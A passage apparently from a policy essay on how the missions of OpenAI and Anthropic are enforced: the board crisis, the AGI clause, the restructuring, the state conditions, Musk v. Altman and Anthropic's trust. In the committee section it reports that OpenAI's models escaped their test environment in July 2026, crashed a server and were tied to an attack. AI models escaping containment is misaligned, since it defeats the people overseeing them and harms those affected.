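On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The signatories complained that the directors had supplied no written evidence and had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Reuters reported the same day that some investors were considering suing the board.

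Late on November 21, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after an outside investigation.

No court had found the dismissal unlawful, and the directors could have refused to resign. But Microsoft was ready to hire almost the entire staff and already had a license to the technology they had built. If the employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company while they continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Refusing to resign might therefore have served the mission worse than resigning, and everyone in the negotiation could see this.

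Nobody knows how many employees would have left, because the board gave way before the threat was tested. Signing a letter that nearly all one's colleagues have signed carries little risk, but moving to Microsoft would have meant exchanging OpenAI equity for terms that the two sides had not yet settled.

One reading of these events is that the board's power to dismiss Altman was workable but the directors misused it. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever later testified in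 *Musk v. Altman* that he had compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The directors had this memo, which might have persuaded more people, but employees saw only about a sentence of explanation.

On the other reading, the board never had the power in a usable form. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that the directors acted in secret because they expected him to undermine them if he knew. A fuller explanation would not have changed the employees' financial interest in his return or Microsoft's ability to hire them. Any board that confronted a popular chief executive would have faced the same threat if the company had a rich partner able to hire its staff.

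The employees' complaint about missing evidence gives the first reading some support, since a documented case against Altman might have divided them. But Microsoft could already hire the staff before the directors made any mistakes, and the directors had no way to make that move harder. A more careful board would probably have won more support, but it would still have needed the staff's consent. The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen after a clear breach of a safety promise, because the directors did not accuse Altman of one. Employees might be less willing to follow a chief executive who had released a model that had plainly failed its tests.

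### AGI and the Microsoft contract

Microsoft's license did not cover AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company, and the nonprofit's board kept the right to decide when AGI had arrived. After that decision, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to the new systems, so OpenAI could choose not to sell AGI if that seemed better for humanity. This limit did not help the directors in November 2023, because nothing OpenAI had built by then counted as AGI and Microsoft could use all of it.

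The clause gave each company a reason to dispute what AGI meant, since OpenAI could escape obligations to Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would then lose valuable rights. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows changes to the clause through the companies' announcements and press reports. According to The Information, the companies agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. A profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it has little to do with danger. It also meant that the nonprofit would gain control of AGI only when OpenAI could pay those investors in full.

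| Date | What establishes that AGI exists | What Microsoft then loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A decision by OpenAI's nonprofit board | Commercial rights to AGI systems |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, as reported | Commercial rights to AGI systems |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by an independent expert panel | Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and, if AGI comes before 2030, its rights to confidential research methods |
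| April 2026 | Nothing in the announced terms depends on AGI | Nothing |

The October 2025 agreement improved the procedure for declaring AGI by having an independent panel check OpenAI's declaration, so neither company would decide alone. But the declaration would now have less effect. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." OpenAI could therefore no longer keep AGI from its largest commercial partner by declaring that it had been achieved.

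In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license through 2032, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The companies did not explicitly announce the end of the clause, but Willison inferred it from that phrase, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

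Both companies benefited from the change, which shows the weakness of putting a promise to the public in a private contract. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the sake of humanity, but only the two companies were parties to the contract, so they could release each other from it, as in Schelling's bet.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Investors had made $26.6 billion of funding depend on a change of structure, so OpenAI had a strong financial reason to, in effect, undo its earlier commitments.

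Outside groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before agreeing not to oppose a revised plan. OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on October 28, 2025. The comparison below draws mainly on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee that had opposed the original proposal.

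| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two at best | Mission alone counts in safety and security decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove the company's directors; approves safety and security decisions |
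| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2 percent, as reported in 2023, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent, as reported | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Stop-and-assist promise | In the Charter | No mention | In the Charter, which the company must publish |

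In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presented the result as a simplification that left the nonprofit (renamed the OpenAI Foundation) in control and gave it major resources before AGI arrives. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz objected that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Whether the nonprofit's 26 percent stake is a large gain or a large loss depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes.

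Here is a simplified version of the exchange, with an invented total for the caps. Suppose that under the old structure the nonprofit would have received 2 percent of all profits until investors had collected $1 trillion, and everything after that. Under the new one it receives 26 percent throughout. If V is OpenAI's total profit in trillions of dollars and is large enough to reach the caps, the two arrangements pay the same when

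V − 1 = 0.26 × V

which gives a V of about $1.35 trillion. At total profits of $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. At $5 trillion it would receive $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new.

Even a modest chance of extreme success can therefore make the old claim worth more than the new one. If the larger figure has a 10 percent chance and the smaller one 90 percent, the old claim is worth $409 billion on average and the new one $247 billion. The example leaves out the warrant, any dilution of the Foundation's shares as OpenAI issues more, and the advantage of having money sooner. The real caps are secret, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation properly.

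The warrant restores some of the Foundation's lost claim on extreme success. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares will grow with the price. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold increase would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that, at the end of 2025, the Foundation's equity was valued at $140.2 billion and its rights to shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion.

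The warrant's effect on incentives is the opposite of the cap's. Investors with capped returns gained nothing from profits beyond the cap, but the warrant rewards the Foundation only if the share price passes a very high threshold. Not For Private Gain warned that this could lead the nonprofit to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The warning matters because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the body with authority to halt a model's release.

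The restructuring also made the nonprofit's power over the chief executive, which had failed in 2023, less direct. The Foundation alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, and those directors oversee its chief executive. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At first, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. By the autumn of 2026, nine of the 11 did, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, so most of the Foundation's directors would be on both sides of any dispute between the two boards.

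The Foundation can also surrender its control. Its right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, and under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up those shares. A stock market listing may put pressure on this arrangement. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without setting a date for it. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a listing.

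### Is the promise to stop and assist still in force?

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles, which some readers took as the end of the Charter's most demanding promise, to stop competing with a safer project. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for such a project. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and contains no promise to stop competing with anyone. In the closest passage, Altman predicts periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could describe a joint pause or a shared research project, and OpenAI would remain a competitor in either case.

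However, Altman did not write that the new principles replaced the Charter, and OpenAI left the Charter on its website. The full promise was still there in June, and Not For Private Gain found it there again in September. The text appears to be the same as in 2019.

OpenAI would also have difficulty deleting it, since publishing the Charter is one of the conditions that the attorneys general set in 2025. Delaware News (2025) described the company as committed to using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got." But the promise is not in the for-profit company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally. A duty to publish a promise is easier to check than a duty to keep it, and OpenAI can publish this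 one while doing nothing to prepare to keep it.

The promise therefore survives in writing, but OpenAI has said little publicly about how it regards it, even though Altman said in *Our principles* that the company will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. Altman's own forecast makes the question urgent. He said in a 2026 interview that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the late-stage race described in the Charter has already begun. OpenAI has not said which rivals it would regard as value-aligned, or who would decide that one of them was ahead.

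## Who can enforce a mission written into a company's founding documents?

If OpenAI released a model it knew was dangerous, a person injured as a result could sue for the injury. But almost nobody outside the company could sue it for abandoning its mission, even though that mission is meant to benefit everyone. A court will hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. Who has standing to enforce a mission depends on whether the mission belongs to a charity or a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI combines the two.

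### A charity's mission

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to enforce its purpose themselves, so American states give the task mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it holds charitable assets and does business in the state.

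An attorney general can decide not to sue, and the beneficiaries cannot force one to act. A charity's own directors can usually sue too, though they may be the people whose conduct is in question. Donors normally lose any say over their money once they give it, unless the gift came with conditions or a state law makes an exception. Elon Musk relied on such an exception when he sued OpenAI.

### A public benefit corporation's mission

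Only shareholders with a large enough combined stake can enforce a public benefit corporation's mission. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares to sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI is unlisted, and a funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, so its shareholders would need about $17 billion worth of shares to bring such a lawsuit.

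Shareholders who meet the threshold would still find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Under Delaware law, directors also owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit. Therefore, only shareholders can sue, and they profit when the company puts its returns first. Not For Private Gain raised this objection to OpenAI's original restructuring plan, under which only shareholders could have acted if the company had grossly disregarded its mission.

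Shareholders can also vote to drop a company's public benefit status. Musk founded his AI company, xAI, as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC reported the change from state records more than a year later. Nevada law requires a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, but the company doesn't need a regulator's consent or have to announce the change. In Delaware, approval by the board and a majority of the voting shares has been enough since 2020, unless the company's certificate of incorporation or another agreement requires more.

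### The California memorandum

OpenAI's company cannot change its mission without the OpenAI Foundation's written approval. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated this requirement, among other terms, before he agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, which led to a memorandum dated October 27, 2025.

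Under paragraph 8 of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding matters of safety and security. Because the rule is in the certificate, it also binds directors who join later. If a profitable model failed a safety test, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's directors could not. OpenAI's directors could still argue that an early release served the mission. They might also treat a question as commercial, since OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a matter of safety and security.

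Under paragraph 9, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from the company's board but lets him attend every board meeting and see all the information the directors regularly receive. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

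This last power lets the committee act on dangers that a promise tied to a particular test would miss. It also makes failure harder to prove, because an outsider can often tell whether a company released a model that had failed a named test, but would struggle to show that four directors should have been more worried.

Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights attached to the Foundation's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count as filed until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study it. He has no veto, so if he objects, he has to persuade the Foundation's directors or go to court.

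Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24), and the memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing (paragraph 27). OpenAI therefore cannot cancel it alone, whereas Anthropic could cancel its promise to pause without anyone else's consent. OpenAI cannot buy the attorney general's agreement, but that agreement does depend on the priorities of an elected official. The memorandum's introduction credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for California's economy, and its first condition is that the company keep its headquarters in the state. An attorney general who wants OpenAI to stay has some reason to agree to changes the company requests.

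The size of the stake is also uncertain, because the memorandum sets no fine. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, but having to appoint a director a few months late would be a small penalty, and an order about a dangerous model might come after the model's release. Paragraphs 22 and 28 pose a larger threat, because they make the attorney general's agreement not to object depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and they reserve all his rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he might be able to challenge the restructuring itself, although a court would probably hesitate to undo it when the company has so many outside investors.

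### Delaware's conditions

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured nearly the same commitments on October 28, 2025. Her office had hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to study the transaction. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI, while Jennings issued a statement that she did not object. Her terms include the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of major governance changes. Only California requires OpenAI to give notice of a move out of California.

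A private settlement is harder with two enforcers, because OpenAI would need both officials to relax a condition that appears in both sets of terms. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings's public statement that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom."

### How the conditions can lose their force

Most of the Foundation's powers last only while it holds its special shares, known as Class N, which its own board can give up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would have 21 days' warning. But the only parties to the California memorandum are the attorney general and the Foundation. If the Foundation no longer controlled the company, he would find it much harder to enforce promises about what the company does.

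Several of the documents that define these powers are not public, including the September 2024 OpenAI board resolution that sets out the committee's authority and the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The memorandum entitles the attorney general to a copy of the contract, so an enforcer can still check it.

Anyone can read the OpenAI Charter, but it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission." An attorney general could argue that these words oblige OpenAI to follow the Charter, including the promise to stop and assist. OpenAI could answer that it agreed only to publish the Charter.

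The overlap between the two boards weakens OpenAI's internal enforcer. Three of the committee's four original members also sit on the company's board. The only exception at first was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI defended the overlap in *Our structure* as a way to avoid "fragmented governance." That is a reasonable aim for running a business, but a committee that may have to stop a product release needs some independence from the company.

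Both attorneys general required the OpenAI Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. For most of that year, OpenAI did not add one. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were appointed in July 2026 and joined both boards. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

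The appointment clearly met Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. Under California's slightly different wording, in paragraph 14, at least one "current" director besides the chair will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer would not satisfy it. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum. Nobody had to leave the company's board, so the appointment did not reduce the number of directors with two sets of duties.

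In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the memorandum's conditions and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with eight more, largely because nothing public suggested otherwise, and judged three potentially breached. The coalition had opposed the original restructuring, so its doubts are unsurprising, but its difficulty in checking suggests that outsiders cannot easily verify compliance. The conditions below are among those that remained uncertain.

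| Condition | What was publicly known by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge (13) | The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026; none was known to work on overseeing the company |
| Most of the company's directors are independent (15) | Altman is the only executive on the board, but six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
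| Independent directors run the committees on audit, pay and nominations (16) | OpenAI had not confirmed that the committees existed |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission (17) | No report yet; the first was due around late October |
| OpenAI's leaders meet regularly with the attorney general's office (18) | Nothing |

The condition on independent directors is weaker than it looks because the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgment. The condition on resources is stronger because the Foundation's board decides what the Foundation needs if it and the company disagree. The committee's apparent lack of staff therefore suggests that the Foundation has not pressed for more, or has not said publicly that it did.

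### Has the committee stopped a release?

The committee's power predates the memorandum. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, The Decoder reported. The other original members were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit ranges from models that might help make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage users' mental health.

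The best evidence of how the committee uses this power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. The committee has therefore affected OpenAI's schedule, while there is no similar evidence that the nonprofit board's reserved control over AGI has had any effect. But Kolter did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The company also complied with both requests, so they are not evidence of what would happen if it refused.

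The committee's role is much less clear in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 4 the models crashed an internal server, and the company resumed testing three days later. No public record shows whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack.

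Halting a release would not have helped, because the models were still unreleased. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and can require safeguards, so it may have the authority to stop a test or a training run, depending on how OpenAI reads the unpublished documents. This uncertainty matters more as models become able to do harm before release.

After the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra, which it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents these steps as the company's own decisions. The committee may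 have pressed for them, but OpenAI has not said so.

Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been carefully describing the nonprofit's duties. Still, his answer fits poorly with a structure that is supposed to give the nonprofit final authority over safety.

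### What the attorneys general have done since

Neither attorney general is publicly known to have gone to court over the 2025 conditions. Bonta did open an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said his office had been engaged with the incident from the start. When discussing the wider industry, he mentioned laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

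Other officials took the same approach. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. Alabama had already joined other states in a letter demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

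Consumer law has practical advantages over the mission-only rule in paragraph 8. Any state can enforce its own consumer law, and officials need not prove what the directors were thinking. A case under paragraph 8 would have to show that the directors considered shareholders' financial interests in a decision about safety, and they are unlikely to have written that down. The rule has not yet been tested in a lawsuit, but it may still influence directors who take it seriously or who worry about being questioned under oath.

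Bonta might still use the memorandum in his investigation. He is one of only two officials who can enforce the conditions, and he has regular access to OpenAI's leaders. If he found that the committee had never heard about the warning signs in June, he could ask whether the Foundation was providing the oversight it had promised him.

### Musk v. Altman

The only attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission that reached trial came from a donor, Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in federal court on August 5, 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had used his donations to build a business for private gain. By October 2025 the claims in dispute included breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud, according to OpenAI's motion asking the judge to reject them without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). Musk also accused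 Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

Musk had earlier asked the court to block the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI might never get approval from the attorneys general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, as OpenAI (2026) recounted in a later filing. For the trial, Musk sought Altman's removal from the board, an order unwinding the for-profit structure, and up to $150 billion in damages, to go to charity.

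The parties disputed whether Musk had the right to sue. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes an argument over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" his donations. Musk's lawyers argued that state law lets donors sue a charity that solicited their gift and then misused it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions attached.

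The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim against Microsoft.

A charitable trust claim had to be filed within three years, so the jury had to decide whether Musk's claim had arisen before August 5, 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes each side's timeline. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 on terms that he said removed the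 limits on profit.

This rule is awkward when a company erodes its mission over many years. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that investors' profits were capped and that the nonprofit was still in charge. By the time he had stronger evidence, the deadline had passed. The rule is meant to stop donors from holding back a grievance until it becomes useful, and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said Musk had done this to attack a competitor. Attorneys general have longer, generally ten years in California, to bring a case over charitable assets.

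The jury reached its verdict without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Murray and Andhov (2026) also see the case as showing how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk had helped found OpenAI and could spend unusually large sums on lawyers, but he still lost because he sued too late. He also ran a competing company, which gave the jurors a reason to doubt his motives. A small donor would have had less of a conflict of interest but could hardly have paid for the case.

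Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had already said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. If Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be further proceedings on the claims the jury left undecided.

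The lawsuit produced information that the 2025 conditions had not. Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit came from sworn testimony. The size of Brockman's stake in OpenAI, about $30 billion, also came from sworn testimony, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The memorandum requires annual public reports but does not require the company to disclose how often the committee intervenes.

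### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The California memorandum does not make the Foundation's special shares lapse if the company lists, and the company generally needs the Foundation's approval to create new shares that can vote on directors. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee's contractual rights would stay the same after a listing.

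Each time the company raised money by issuing new shares, it would weaken the Foundation's protection against other shareholders, who can remove some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the removal needs about 90 percent of the other votes to pass. If new shares reduced the Foundation's holding to 22 percent, a removal would need about 85 percent of the other votes. Removal would still be difficult, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

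Listing OpenAI's shares would also bring in new enforcers. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Shareholders would need to hold $2 million of stock, down from about $17 billion, to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Many funds and some wealthy individuals could afford that. Anthropic's shareholders already have this lower threshold.

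The lower threshold would equally help a fund that wanted to sue the directors for sacrificing too much profit. OpenAI's directors could answer that the decision concerned safety, where their certificate of incorporation forbade them to consider profit. They would not have that defense for other decisions, such as how cheaply to offer a product or how much research to publish.

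## Can Anthropic's trust overrule the company?

Unlike a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) have no authority to halt a model's release. They elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and can remove them, so they could stop a release only by persuading the company's leaders or by changing who sits on its board. Anthropic has therefore staked control of its board. The trustees decide for themselves when directors have neglected the mission, so no particular event triggers the loss of control. How seriously managers need to take the trustees depends on whether they will act and on who can take their power away. Anthropic redistributed the votes around the Trust when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026.

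### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust into its investment documents in 2021 and created the present one in 2023. It explained at the time that a company's directors answer to its shareholders, while the public may suffer the worst effects of AI without any contract with the company. Being a public benefit corporation lets Anthropic's directors consider the public but gives them no personal reason to do so, while the Trust gives one to directors whose seats depend on the trustees.

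An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the children for whom a parent sets money aside, and they can sue trustees who neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue a stated aim without beneficiaries. Its aim is to ensure that Anthropic balances shareholders' returns against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trust agreement gives the right to enforce this aim to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. If the trustees lost interest in safety, the parties named to enforce the agreement would be the company they oversee and its investors.

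The trustees' power comes from Class T shares, which carry the right to elect and remove some of the directors. At first this meant one director out of five, rising to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on the world grow. It also wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure. When it created the Class T shares, it added a board seat for its newer investors.

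The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. They own no Anthropic shares, but the company pays them for their time. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

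Under an agreement with Anthropic, trustees can request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' secrets or when the effort would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit. It must also notify the trustees before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees then have time to object or to act through their directors, but Anthropic does not need the trustees' consent.

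### The shareholders' failsafe

Trustees who choose their own successors could run a company badly for decades, and no one could vote them out. Anthropic therefore provided three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe."

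Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the Trust was an experiment. It wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo, but thought few people get such a structure right on the first attempt. The required majority would rise as the trustees gained power, because corrections would be less necessary and more would be at stake. Morley and his colleagues added that the failsafe protects shareholders against the trustees' actions.

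Anthropic did not give the thresholds in 2023. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, later obtained the certificate of incorporation from Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights in the certificate either group by group or by a single count of all votes. The thresholds below refer to preferred shares, which investors buy in private funding rounds.

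| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group: founders' voting shares | More than 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Group by group: first-round (Series A) preferred shares | More than 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Group by group: other voting preferred shares | More than 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Or a single count of all votes, leaving out Class T | 75 percent | 85 percent |
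| In either case, the board | 75 percent of directors | 75 percent of directors |

The group-by-group route was easier than the word "supermajority" suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that the founders had 15 percent of the votes, first-round investors 10 percent, other preferred shareholders 45 percent and everyone else 30 percent. Until November 2025, a bare majority of each of the first three groups would have been enough, or just over 35 percent of all votes. Under the later thresholds, the same route needed 50 percent. AI Lab Watch called Anthropic's public description odd and misleading if it referred to these rules. The founders could still block this route if they voted together.

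The need for board approval gave the trustees more protection. With five directors, 75 percent approval takes four votes, so once the trustees had elected three directors, at least two of those directors would have had to agree to weaken the Trust. With seven directors, it takes six votes, so at least three of the Trust's four directors would have had to agree. Since trustees can remove the directors they elect, this comes close to a veto over changes to the certificate, but only if the trustees fill their seats. On a board of five with a single Trust-elected director, the other four could have approved a change without him.

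The Trust also depends on documents other than the certificate. Shareholders could instead amend the trust agreement, for example to change how trustees are chosen. AI Lab Watch expected most of the shareholders' power over the Trust to come from this agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and in particular from their right to enforce it. Their right to amend it seems more dangerous. A shareholder who sued the trustees would have to persuade a court that they had departed from the Trust's purpose, but shareholders with enough votes could amend the agreement without going to court.

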